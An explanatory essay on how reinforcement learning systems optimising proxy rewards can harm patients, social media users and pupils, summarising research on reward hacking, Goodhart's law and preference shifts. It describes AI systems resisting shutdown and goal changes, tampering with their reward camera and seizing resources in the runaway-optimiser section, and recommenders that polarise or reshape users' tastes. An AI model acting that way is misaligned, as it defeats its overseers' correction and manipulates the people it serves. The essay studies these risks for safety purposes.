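# Near-term societal risks of reinforcement learning in medicine, social media and education

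## Reinforcement learning, proxy rewards and the runaway optimiser

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system chooses actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its choices to collect more reward over time. The pathologist William Thompson posed an early version of this problem in 1933, as the researchers Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter recount in an article for The Conversation. He asked how to assign two untested treatments to a population of patients to cure the most people. In RL terms, the treatments were the actions and each cure was a reward.

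RL software has beaten human champions at the board game Go and the racing game Gran Turismo. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical problems that arise when RL acts on people, points out that in such successes the software could usually practise at length, in the real setting or a faithful simulator, and the rules changed little afterwards. Medicine, social media and education seldom offer either condition. They also lack the score that a game provides. Nobody can directly measure health, a person's interests or understanding, so the builders of an RL system choose a number to stand in for what they care about. The concern is how people are affected when software maximises that number.

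### How the loop works

Gazi and colleagues describe HeartSteps, a phone app designed to encourage its users to walk more. Several times a day, the app decides whether to send a message suggesting a walk. Researchers have deployed it four times, first with sedentary adults and later with people who had high blood pressure or obesity.

At each decision, the app records a *state*, which is whatever it has measured about the user and the moment, such as the time, location, heart rate and perhaps a stress rating from a short survey. It then takes an *action*, which here is to send a message or not. Next it receives a *reward*, a number the designers have defined so that higher is better, such as the steps the user takes in the next half hour. The situation changes, the app records a new state, and the loop repeats. The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. A crude policy for this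 app might send a message with probability 0.7 when the user has been sitting for an hour and never when the user is driving.

Learning means changing the policy so that it brings in more reward, and "more" covers the whole run of decisions. The usual target is the expected value of a discounted sum:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

R₁ is the next reward and R₂ is the one after it. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is at least 0 and less than 1, and it shrinks rewards more the later they come. It sets the *horizon*, which is how far ahead the system counts rewards. Gazi and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) decisions, which is about ten decisions when γ = 0.9 and about a hundred when γ = 0.99.

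An example with invented figures shows how the discount factor, γ, can change which policy is better. Suppose a message adds 0.2 to the expected reward now but irritates the user, which takes 0.05 off each of the next ten rewards. With γ = 0.9, the discounted losses come to about 0.29, so the better policy is not to send the message. With γ = 0.5, they come to about 0.05, so the better policy is to send it, even though the user is just as irritated. Designers sometimes have good reason to choose the shorter horizon. Gazi and colleagues explain that a smaller γ makes estimates steadier when data are scarce, but also tilts the system towards short-term outcomes.

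The app also starts with no data on whether evening messages work, and it can only get that data by sending some. It therefore has to *explore*, trying actions that may turn out badly, as well as *exploit* what has worked so far. One simple scheme usually takes the action that looks best so far and otherwise picks one at random. Bad guesses are harmless in a game, but with a person each one loses some goodwill, and after enough of them the user deletes the app.

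### Variants, and three tests

A *bandit* drops part of this loop by picking one action at a time and ignoring how that action changes later situations. Formally, it is RL with a horizon of one decision. Researchers often use bandits in adaptive experiments, where each decision concerns a different person and the software gradually shifts newcomers towards the treatment or lesson that has done best so far. A bandit is a poorer fit for the walking app, because the app acts on the same user repeatedly and each action leaves that user a little more or less willing to respond to the next.

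RL methods also differ in where their data come from. *Online RL* updates its policy while it is in use, whereas *offline RL* learns a policy from past records. Offline RL is attractive in hospitals because it doesn't require trying actions on patients. But the records show only the outcomes of decisions people actually made, so it is hard to know how a new policy would have performed. Estimating this from the records is called *off-policy evaluation*. Engineers often alternate between the two methods, using the log of one release to prepare the next.

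RL also differs from supervised prediction, the more familiar kind of machine learning. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates the difference with an example from online video. A supervised model predicts how long a user will watch a given clip, and its makers judge it by its accuracy, whereas an RL system chooses the next clip so that the user watches for longer.

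In commercial practice, the line between prediction and RL is not sharp. A company can rank clips with a predictor, show the top one, and retrain the predictor every night on what users then did. Gilbert and colleagues observe that such retraining creates feedback, since the model's outputs shape its next batch of data, and they describe firms' strategic use of prediction models as a kind of "human-driven RL". Their account of what distinguishes RL yields three tests for a system in use: whether it learns from the results of its own actions, whether it takes later consequences into account, and whether it explores. The results for versions of the walking app are as follows.

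| Version of the app | Learns from its own actions | Counts later consequences | Explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timetable of messages | No | No | No |
| Response predictor with nightly retraining | Partly | No | No |
| Bandit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offline policy, frozen at launch | No | Yes | No |
| Online RL with a long horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last row is RL in the full sense. The middle rows share some of its features, and the differences affect which harms are possible. A frozen policy cannot hurt anyone by experimenting, and a bandit cannot plan a gradual change in its user. But in every row except the first, somebody chose a number to optimise, so harms from that choice can occur in any of them. We cannot tell which of these systems a social media platform runs from the word "algorithm" in press coverage.

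### Why the number is a stand-in

An outcome can serve as a reward only if software can record it and it comes soon enough and often enough to guide the next choice. The outcomes people want from medicine and schooling usually come too late or too rarely. Gazi and colleagues give the example of a person's cardiovascular health after six months, which can be measured only long after the hundreds of small decisions that contributed to it. Statisticians therefore build a substitute from earlier outcomes that are causally linked to the later one, or from a combination of earlier and later outcomes. This substitute is a *proxy reward*, a measurable quantity that the system maximises in place of the outcome people want, which is called the *true objective*.

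In medicine, 90-day survival can serve as a proxy reward for survival in good health. Hospitals can find it in their records, and it is clearly valuable. But a patient who has gone home well and a patient who is alive on a ventilator receive the same score, and outcomes after day 90 don't count.

Social media companies can log watch time to the second as a stand-in for a user's interests, but the log doesn't distinguish time the user enjoyed from time the user regrets. Gilbert and colleagues note that people on Twitter presumably want to share and read things that add value to their lives, which is different from spending time on the site.

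Teaching software can use whether a student gets the next answer right as a proxy for understanding. This measure is attractive mainly because it is available within a minute. But easier questions and generous hints raise the score without making the student better able to do the problem a month later.

People chose these proxies because each rises and falls with its true objective over the ordinary range of medical, editorial or teaching decisions. But an optimiser can find actions that raise the proxy reward while failing or damaging the true objective, which is called *reward hacking*. The standard example is a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded points, assuming that a boat that scored well would also win. The trained boat drove in circles, knocking over the same targets, and never finished the race. Theorists have formal results on whether, and under what conditions, optimising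 a proxy must eventually lower the true objective.

*The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby, 2021) is an early survey of how deep RL, the combination of RL with neural networks, could affect society. It discusses the boat example and separates it from a problem that can arise even when the reward is carefully specified. A reward can capture exactly what a company intended and still hurt others, because the company's interests differ from its users' interests. Content that people enjoy and content that provokes them can both increase engagement (clicks, watch time, return visits), and the revenue is the same. The survey cites, but does not test, a suggestion by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that feeds built to maximise clicks have changed users' preferences to make those users more predictable. A *preference shift* is a change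 in what users want that is caused by the system's own actions.

### The runaway optimiser

The best-known fear about goal-seeking machines is that a similar gap between the stated goal and the intended one could end in disaster for everyone. In the standard example, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers have made a mistake in its goal system, and it converts first the Earth and then growing regions of space into paperclip factories.

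The computer scientist Steve Omohundro supplied the general reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which uses the word "drives" for tendencies that advanced systems of any design will have unless their designers explicitly counteract them. His example was a chess robot.

1. Intelligence and goals vary independently. More or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, a claim that Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis.
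2. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and a self-improving one becomes more consistent in doing so. Omohundro's illustration of inconsistency, in his 2008 talk on the drives, is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who burns fuel going in circles. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove such flaws.
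3. Some means serve almost any goal. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, and a robot with a new goal plays less of it. More resources, better algorithms and extra copies all mean more or better chess.
4. A sufficiently capable system will therefore protect itself, guard its goal against change and acquire resources, with no malice and whatever its goal happens to be.
5. Barriers do not hold it for long. If the goal calls for getting round a restriction, the restriction becomes one more problem to solve.
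6. A superintelligence would probably have the power to defeat any attempt to stop it.
7. If its designers have mis-stated its goal, then, people will be unable to correct the error, and the system will pursue the wrong goal to the limit.

Omohundro allows exceptions to premise 4. For instance, a machine whose goal is to turn itself off will not protect itself. But he regards such goals as irrelevant to most real systems.

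He also considered wireheading, a failure named after experiments in which rats ignored food and pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres. A chess robot presumably keeps a register of games won. If its goal is to make the register as large as possible, it can increase the count without playing chess. Omohundro thought designers could avoid this by writing the goal in terms of what they want to happen in the world. That remedy is harder to apply to an RL system, because the system receives its goal as a signal through some physical channel.

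Cohen, Hutter and the Oxford engineer Michael Osborne based a separate argument on that fact in their AI Magazine paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). An "agent" here means an RL system that acts, and the word doesn't imply awareness. Their argument applies even if the operator is careful. In Cohen and Hutter's version for The Conversation, a magic box displays a perfectly accurate number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and the agent receives that number as its reward through a camera.

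8. To maximise reward, an advanced agent has to work out what its reward depends on. Past experience fits two hypotheses equally well: reward matches the number on the box, or reward matches the number the camera sees.
9. An agent without a strong built-in bias on such details will treat both as plausible, and if a test is cheap it will run one, for example by holding a piece of paper with another number on it in front of the camera.
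10. The test comes out in favour of the camera. From then on the agent acts to maximise what the camera sees, and the state of the world no longer matters to it except as a means.
11. That aim is never complete. The agent can always spend more energy on lowering the chance that an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a meddling human will disturb the camera.
12. If an agent can gain that much power, and if sufficiently advanced agents beat humans in direct competition, the agent will take the energy that people need to live.

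The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* makes the same argument with a different example. An agent receives reward when its camera detects a human smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person over the lens, and it might then eliminate anyone likely to remove it. Cohen and his co-authors say their conclusion depends on their assumptions, and they ask technical researchers to look for designs that violate one of them.

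### Harms that the reward leaves out

The harms at issue in medicine, social media and education are losses to people that fall short of catastrophe. They occur while the system is working as designed, and its reward does not measure them.

Suppose the walking app's designers reward a tap on a message within ten minutes, as a convenient sign that the user has noticed it. The app learns to send more messages at midnight, because some users are lying awake with their phones beside them and respond quickly. Those users sleep worse, even though the software has no fault and the company's dashboard shows a rising response rate. This definition excludes a bug that sends four hundred messages in an hour, which is a malfunction, and the theft and sale of location data, which is a crime, though both are serious. It also excludes the loss of a user who gets fed up and deletes the app. The reward falls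 when that user's taps stop, so a system with a long enough horizon can learn to avoid losing users, but no amount of further learning will correct the lost sleep, because it doesn't affect the reward.

"Short of catastrophe" limits the scale of a harm, but the harm can still be serious. The definition can include a death, such as that of a patient who dies on day 100 after a reward based on 90-day survival counted them as a success. It can also include a slight loss shared by a very large number of users.

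Whittlestone and colleagues warned of such harms in 2021. They wrote that the side effects of a chosen reward could be less obvious than accidents and greater in scale, and that people might not notice a slightly wrong objective until too late. Their survey also covers human oversight, dangerous exploration, surveillance, misuse and jobs, and most of it concerns what might happen. The few practical uses they could list were more relevant notifications on Facebook, cooling in Google's data centres, electronic trading and robotics. Clinical decision support and online education were still prospects. The survey is good evidence that researchers saw the problem early, but it contains little evidence of how much harm had occurred.

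A reward can omit a loss for several reasons. The designers may have left it out, as with sleep. It may fall beyond the horizon, like the irritation in the calculation with γ = 0.5. It may also affect people whom the system does not observe. Gilbert and colleagues give an example of the last kind from video platforms, where a recommender that favours attention-grabbing clips gives video makers a reason to produce more outrage and conspiracy content. The recommender's log records this only as an increase in the number of clips that people watch to the end.

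## When maximising a proxy makes things worse

Maximising a reward that omits something can harm what it omits, but does not always do so. Software that is not rewarded for a pupil's understanding might leave that understanding much as it was. Theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which the omission causes harm. Much depends on whether what the reward includes and what it omits compete for the same limited resource, such as a pupil's time.

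### An hour with a tutor

In an invented example, a teaching program has a pupil for 60 minutes a day. It spends x minutes on drill for the test and y minutes on understanding, so x + y = 60. The true value of the hour is √x + √y, so both activities matter equally and each extra minute of either adds a little less than the minute before, but the program is rewarded only for x.

| Minutes of drill (the proxy reward) | Minutes on understanding | True value |
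|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 10.2 |
| 30 | 30 | 11.0 |
| 50 | 10 | 10.2 |
| 60 | 0 | 7.7 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes of drill, the proxy and the true value rise together, so a school that checked then would have good reason to trust the proxy. After that the true value falls, and at 50 minutes it is back where it started. The final switch, which removes the last minute of understanding, lowers it by 0.9 on its own.

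Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits the possible combinations, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The system maximises a fixed reward that covers only some of the attributes.

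Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is at its floor. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the system could score higher by moving some of its resources to a rewarded attribute, so it would not have settled. For the tutor, the floor is zero minutes spent on understanding.

Pushing an omitted attribute to its floor does not always cause a loss. If a minute of drill were always worth twice a minute of understanding, however many minutes the pupil had already done, an hour of pure drill would be best. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this, and their second theorem gives the conditions under which loss is certain. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. Diminishing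 returns, as in the tutor example, are a typical way to meet the first condition. When that condition holds and the floor is low enough, the true value can fall below any given level, whichever incomplete set of attributes the designer rewards and however the optimiser works. The pupil's loss stops at 7.7 only because minutes cannot go below zero, and health may have a lower floor.

Their illustration is a feed with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The true value is the sum of the four, and users' finite attention limits the sum of their squares to 100. When the designers reward revenue and engagement quality, true value rises, levels off and then drops. It ends below its starting point whichever pair of attributes they reward. A balanced feed, with five of each attribute, is worth 20, while a feed that fully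 maximises revenue and engagement quality is worth about 14 and has none of the other two. The example is hypothetical and uses no data from a real feed.

Much of the damage depends on nobody intervening. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the system must hold every attribute the proxy omits at its present level, a suitably chosen proxy can rise only when the true value does. People can also revise the reward at regular intervals, rewarding whatever currently adds the most value per unit of resource and changing the reward before that stops being true. For the tutor, this means rewarding drill at x = 10, when a minute of drill adds more than twice as much as the lost minute of understanding takes away, and stopping at x = 30. This is guaranteed to work only if the system does not waste resources and does not change things faster than people can react. Somebody must also know when understanding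 has become the scarcer of the two, but the school adopted its proxy because it had no measure of understanding.

### Which proxies are safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more broadly when optimising any proxy, complete or not, could lead to worse behaviour. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner.

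If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is incomplete but safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Rounding off differences can go wrong in a similar way. Rewarding each room equally is safe when the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is unsafe when the kitchen is worth 3, because cleaning the attic and bedroom outscores cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5. As a rule of thumb, the details the owner leaves out must not together outweigh any single thing the reward includes.

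Even the two-room proxy can give a higher score to a robot that cleans less, once robots can act at random, as RL systems do when they explore. A robot that cleans only the attic, on six days in ten, averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that cleans the kitchen every day and the attic every other day averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that if a system can choose any mixture of actions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or give every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training. Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often each action occurs in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change of policy will raise one and lower the other. Excluding the policies that score badly on the proxy does not remove the problem.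 Useful unhackable proxies do always exist when the system can choose only from a finite list of policies that differ in what they do, as when a hospital system must pick one of a dozen fixed protocols, with no random mixing.

The definition is so strict that a proxy counts as hackable if it ranks one pair of policies wrongly, even if training would never produce those policies. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", and cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five.

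Another test compares the end result with current practice. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) start from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some existing policy. They count the proxy as hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the existing one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as the less strict of the two. The tutor still fails this test, because drill and true value rise together around x = 10 but maximum drill leaves the pupil with 7.7 instead of 10.2. This comparison is probably more useful for a hospital, because the alternative to a learned policy is what its doctors already do.

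### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The general pattern is known as *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The law is popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that often occur together.

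*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If a test score is true ability plus luck, the top scorers tend to be both abler and luckier than average. If ability and luck follow bell curves of equal spread, a pupil who scores 3 points above average is, on average, only 1.5 points above average in ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this as the easiest form to handle, because a statistician can predict the shortfall and allow for it.

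In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relationship between the proxy and the goal. If a school's records covered only pupils who did 5 to 25 minutes of drill, the school would find that more drill went with better results, but it would have no data on what happens at 60 minutes.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal, but the system raises the proxy in a way that bypasses the reason for the correlation. For example, a teacher can raise students' scores by altering their marks, without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a subtler example from language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often longer. A model that learns to write longer answers can then collect more reward without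 being more informative.

In the *adversarial* form, other people respond to the proxy in ways that serve their own aims. In a well-known but possibly legendary example, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras. A modern example is video makers turning to outrage because a recommender promotes it.

These mechanisms can make optimisation less useful than the score suggests, or make it harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the first outcome the weak law and the second the strong law. They prove that which one applies depends on how common very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are. Suppose that watch time usually tracks a viewer's interest to within a few minutes, but a few clips hold people for hours for reasons unrelated to their interests. A system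 that searches for the highest watch times will mostly find those clips. A proxy's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether it is safe to optimise heavily.

### Short and long horizons

The choice of horizon can do harm as well as the choice of what the reward counts, as with the walking app's irritating messages. Suppose an app earns a reward of 1 for each click on its notifications. Policy A sends so many that the user clicks once a day for ten days and then deletes the app. Policy B sends fewer and gets 0.6 clicks a day for a hundred days, for a total of 60 clicks to A's 10. With a discount factor of 0.5, A has the higher discounted return, 2.0 to 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.99, B's is higher, 38.0 to 9.6. The two are equal at a discount factor of about 0.91, which gives an effective horizon of roughly eleven days.

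This is an argument for longer planning horizons. Gilbert and colleagues judged in 2022 that the recommenders on the large social platforms had horizons too short to distinguish content that happens to engage people from content they value.

But lengthening the horizon does not account for every later harm. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant whose task ends when a dissatisfied person stops using it. A disruptive answer may keep harming that person afterwards, but the assistant's reward stops at that point. The paper borrows the term "limited liability" for this. In its example, even adding a penalty for the worst outcome does not change the assistant's behaviour.

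A long horizon also rewards a policy for changing the user, even if this means fewer clicks at first. A policy C, again with invented figures, sends notifications for twenty days on a subject the user finds rather dull, and gets 0.4 clicks a day. By then the user has acquired a taste for the subject, and C gets 0.9 clicks a day for the next eighty days.

| Policy | Score with discount factor 0.5 | Score with discount factor 0.99 |
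|---|---|---|
| A: pester the user until they leave | 2.0 | 9.6 |
| B: serve the tastes the user already has | 1.2 | 38.0 |
| C: change the user's tastes, then serve the new ones | 0.8 | 48.0 |

The long horizon that ruled out A now favours C. The score is 48.0 whether the user has acquired a taste for chamber music or for celebrity feuds. Gilbert and colleagues describe a similar risk in feeds, where a recommender that plans further ahead could learn to recognise when someone is about to log off and show them something to keep them there. This blurs the line between valuable and habit-forming content. Researchers have produced such preference shifts in simulated users.

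### Incentives that training can reveal

One response is to deliberately keep the horizon short, so that the system isn't rewarded for the later effects of changing people. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this protection can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own incoming data. For example, a recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. The paper calls an incentive *present* if the behaviour would raise the system's score, and *hidden* if the learning method still would not pick up that behaviour.

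The researchers tested this with a deliberately simple game. In each round an agent either cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point now and takes a full point off the next round. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so only the present round should count and the agent should defect. Ordinary learning algorithms defected almost every time. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a system in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate, giving up reward now for reward later, although nobody had changed the reward or the discount factor. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores when they were compared, so they survived.

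Q-learning, a standard RL method, also settled on cooperation in three of five runs, without any outer selection. The agent usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefits of having cooperated the round before. This made cooperation look better than it was. If the population result carries over, a company that tries several short-sighted versions of a feed and keeps the one with the best quarterly figures could also select for long-term influence, though Krueger and colleagues tested only automated selection.

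They also simulated a news site. Showing readers a story raised their interest in its topic, and how often they came back depended on how much the top story interested them. Recommenders with population-based training became accurate sooner, but their readers' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of readers shifted more quickly. The extra drift appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, population-based training produced less drift than ordinary training. Because the researchers built drift into the simulation, the experiment measures what the training method adds, not how easily real readers change.

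They proposed rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed in one copy long enough to benefit from the changes it had made there. This greatly reduced the problem in the small tests but did not work well on the simulated news site. They add that removing an incentive to change people differs from giving a system an incentive to keep people as they are. Readers also change their minds because of good arguments and evidence, and a recommender should not work against that.

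### Which preferences count

If a system can change what people want, it is no longer obvious what its true objective should be. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) presents a formal model of this case. Standard RL uses one fixed reward function, whereas this model has one for each set of preferences a person might hold, and the system's actions can change which preferences the person holds. The same event can then be good according to the person's earlier preferences and bad according to their later ones, or the reverse.

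A user under policy C might at first regard eighty days of celebrity feuds as a waste of time but, by day 50, enjoy every one. A designer who scores the system by the later preferences rewards it for making people easy to please. Scoring by the earlier preferences is also flawed, because it would penalise a literature teacher whose pupils come to love books that once bored them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight natural definitions of alignment and found that each one either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

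This result weakens the hope that better measurement of what users want would be enough. A system that maximises a perfect measure of user satisfaction, updated daily, can still raise its score by changing what satisfies users.

### Four choices for the designer

People make many of these decisions before training begins. Gilbert and colleagues sort them into four types and pair each with a risk. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) is a shorter account by some of the same researchers. Most of the examples involve self-driving cars.

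| Design choice | Associated risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the system plans | Inappropriate flow of information | A short-sighted car brakes hard at the stop sign; a far-sighted one crawls to save fuel |
| What counts as reward | Reward hacking | An agent that should cross a maze goes round the outside |
| What information the system receives | Regulatory capture | A car whose sensors cover only the road surface shifts the burden of safety to pedestrians |
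| How many learning systems share the setting | Goodhart's law | Cars that minimise their own travel time crowd out human drivers |

*Inappropriate flow* means that information crosses boundaries that law or custom had kept in place. A longer planning horizon can cause this because the system needs information from more parts of people's lives. A tutoring system that planned over a whole school career, for example, might need records from home as well as from class. *Regulatory capture* usually means that an industry has come to control its regulator, but Gilbert and colleagues use it for a system so dominant that everyone else must deal with the field in terms of the inputs its designers chose. If a hospital's software took in blood pressure and laboratory results but not reports of pain, staff would have a reason to focus on the measurements it uses.

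The fourth risk is narrower than its name suggests and close to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial form. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms reacted to one another and briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars of market value.

The pairing in the table is only approximate. Policy A causes harm through the horizon, and the tutor's reward fails partly because the program had no information about students' understanding. The typology also doesn't indicate how likely each risk is, and it is most useful as a list of questions to ask about a system before launch. Lambert and colleagues add that designers can rarely predict how people outside the system, such as video makers, will adapt to it, so they recommend continuing documentation, which they call Reward Reports.

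### The size of the harm

The theorems establish that a loss can occur, or must occur under stated conditions, but they do not determine its size. Suppose understanding has a weight w in the tutor example, so that the true value is √x + w√y. With w = 1, as before, an hour of pure drill gives the pupil 29% less than the best attainable value. With w = 3 the loss is 68%, and with w = 0.1 it is 0.5%. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem applies to all three cases. Finding out which case is closest to a real pupil requires measuring understanding directly.

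How far a system pushes its proxy matters just as much. A pupil whose tutor stops at 35 minutes of drill is almost as well off as under the best split. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a system that pushes a fixed reward to its limit, but a company may revise its metrics every few months, and its software may not optimise them very well. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had "usually been avoidable in practice", given some care.

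That record is limited reassurance about stronger systems. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy, then collapsed suddenly as training continued. In Krueger and colleagues' simulation, the extra drift in readers' interests appeared only among the more accurate recommenders. A feed or a tutor that has done no damage so far may not yet have reached the point where the proxy and the true objective stop improving together, and the theory does not show where that point lies for any deployed system.

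## Simulated users, students and patients

Studying how an RL system changes its users is difficult because the experiment could harm them, and because researchers cannot observe people's preferences directly and so cannot be certain what changed. To avoid both problems, researchers can write a program that simulates a person and train the RL system on it. They can then inspect the simulated person's hidden state at any time. However, every result depends on how they wrote the program.

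### A feed that polarises its readers

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) simulates a feed that recommends 30 political posts to one user, one at a time. Each post comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The simulated user consists of three probabilities, one for clicking on a post from each source. A "strong left" user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. The system earns a reward of 1 for each click, and its discount factor of 0.999 makes the last click worth nearly as much as the first. It observes how many posts of each kind it has shown and how many the user clicked on, but not the three probabilities.

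The experiment also depends on a rule about how users react to opposing views. Each time a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts rises on average, up to a maximum of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way, and centrists do not change. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the rule on studies by Christopher Bail and colleagues, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised, but they assumed that stronger views lead to more clicks.

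The system was trained with Q-learning on two left-wing users, two right-wing users and one centrist. With a left-wing user, the learned policy went through three phases.

1. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing content, and the clicks revealed what kind of user it had.
2. For the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing posts, which the user seldom clicked on.
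3. For the second half, it showed mainly left-wing posts to a user who now clicked on them more often.

Right-wing users got the mirror image. The same phases appeared with four new users whom the system had not met in training.

A calculation with an invented effect size shows how this can increase clicks. Suppose each right-wing post raises the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a tenth, from 40% to 44% after the first post and so on. Thirty left-wing posts bring 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones bring about 18, because the chance has reached its ceiling by then. Without the polarisation effect, the same sequence brings only 9.9 clicks, and right-wing posts only reduce clicks once the system has identified the user's politics. Any effect above about 2.6% per post is enough for at least one right-wing post to increase the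 average number of clicks.

The direct test of the polarisation rule's effect would be to train the same system with the rule switched off. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this comparison to define the exploitation of user tampering, which occurs when the policy recommends something different from what it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on preferences. But they report no such run. Their nearest substitute is the centrist, whom the system cannot polarise and whose initial tastes it followed. This is reasonable evidence that the polarisation rule drives the behaviour, though the centrist also started with different tastes from the other four users.

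They also tested a simple alternative that showed random posts for the first third of the run and then showed only posts from the source with the best click rate. It got about as many clicks as the learned policy. Deliberately polarising users therefore gained the system few extra clicks, yet repeated training runs kept producing policies that did it. A company could drop such a policy and lose almost no clicks, but it would have no reason to do so if it looked only at its click figures.

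### Deciding which shifts to penalise

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a company could detect before launch that its feed would shift users' preferences, and train the feed to avoid doing so. In their simulation, a user's taste is a direction on a circle, and items close to that direction get more engagement. Users start near 130 degrees and drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, a rule the researchers adapted from an economic theory of chosen preferences. The researchers also made users' choices less random when their tastes are near 80 or 270 degrees. Predictable users are easier to please, so a feed can get more engagement by moving users towards those points.

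The team compared a short-sighted policy with a long-horizon RL policy and scored the recommended items in three ways. The first score measures engagement given the user's tastes at the time. The second measures how much the same items would have appealed to the user's initial tastes. The third uses the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed. The reward for the penalised versions gave all three scores equal weight.

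| Policy | Engagement | Appeal to initial tastes | Appeal to tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon RL produced the most engagement and drove users' tastes into one small region of the circle. The content it showed them had slightly negative value when judged by their initial tastes. The short-sighted policy shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but by less.

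The penalty prevented most of this shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30% for the long-horizon policy, which a company funded by advertising would probably not consider slight. The penalised policy also scored well on measures it had been trained to maximise, which shows that the training worked but is little evidence that the measures were the right ones.

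Choosing the measures is the hard part. Initial tastes are a flawed standard because, as in the example of the literature teacher, they count welcome changes as harm. Ideally, the researchers would compare a feed's effect with how people's tastes would develop if they could see all the available content and choose freely. Nobody can collect such data, so the researchers use the random feed instead. But a random feed also influences tastes. If most of a library is celebrity gossip, random picks will be mostly gossip. In the simulation, tastes under the random feed drifted towards the opposite point from the one the engagement-driven feeds favoured. The two standards therefore disagree, and neither measures whether a change was good for the user.

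The researchers call their standards "safe shifts" for this reason. A departure from these standards calls for a closer look, but some flagged shifts will be harmless.

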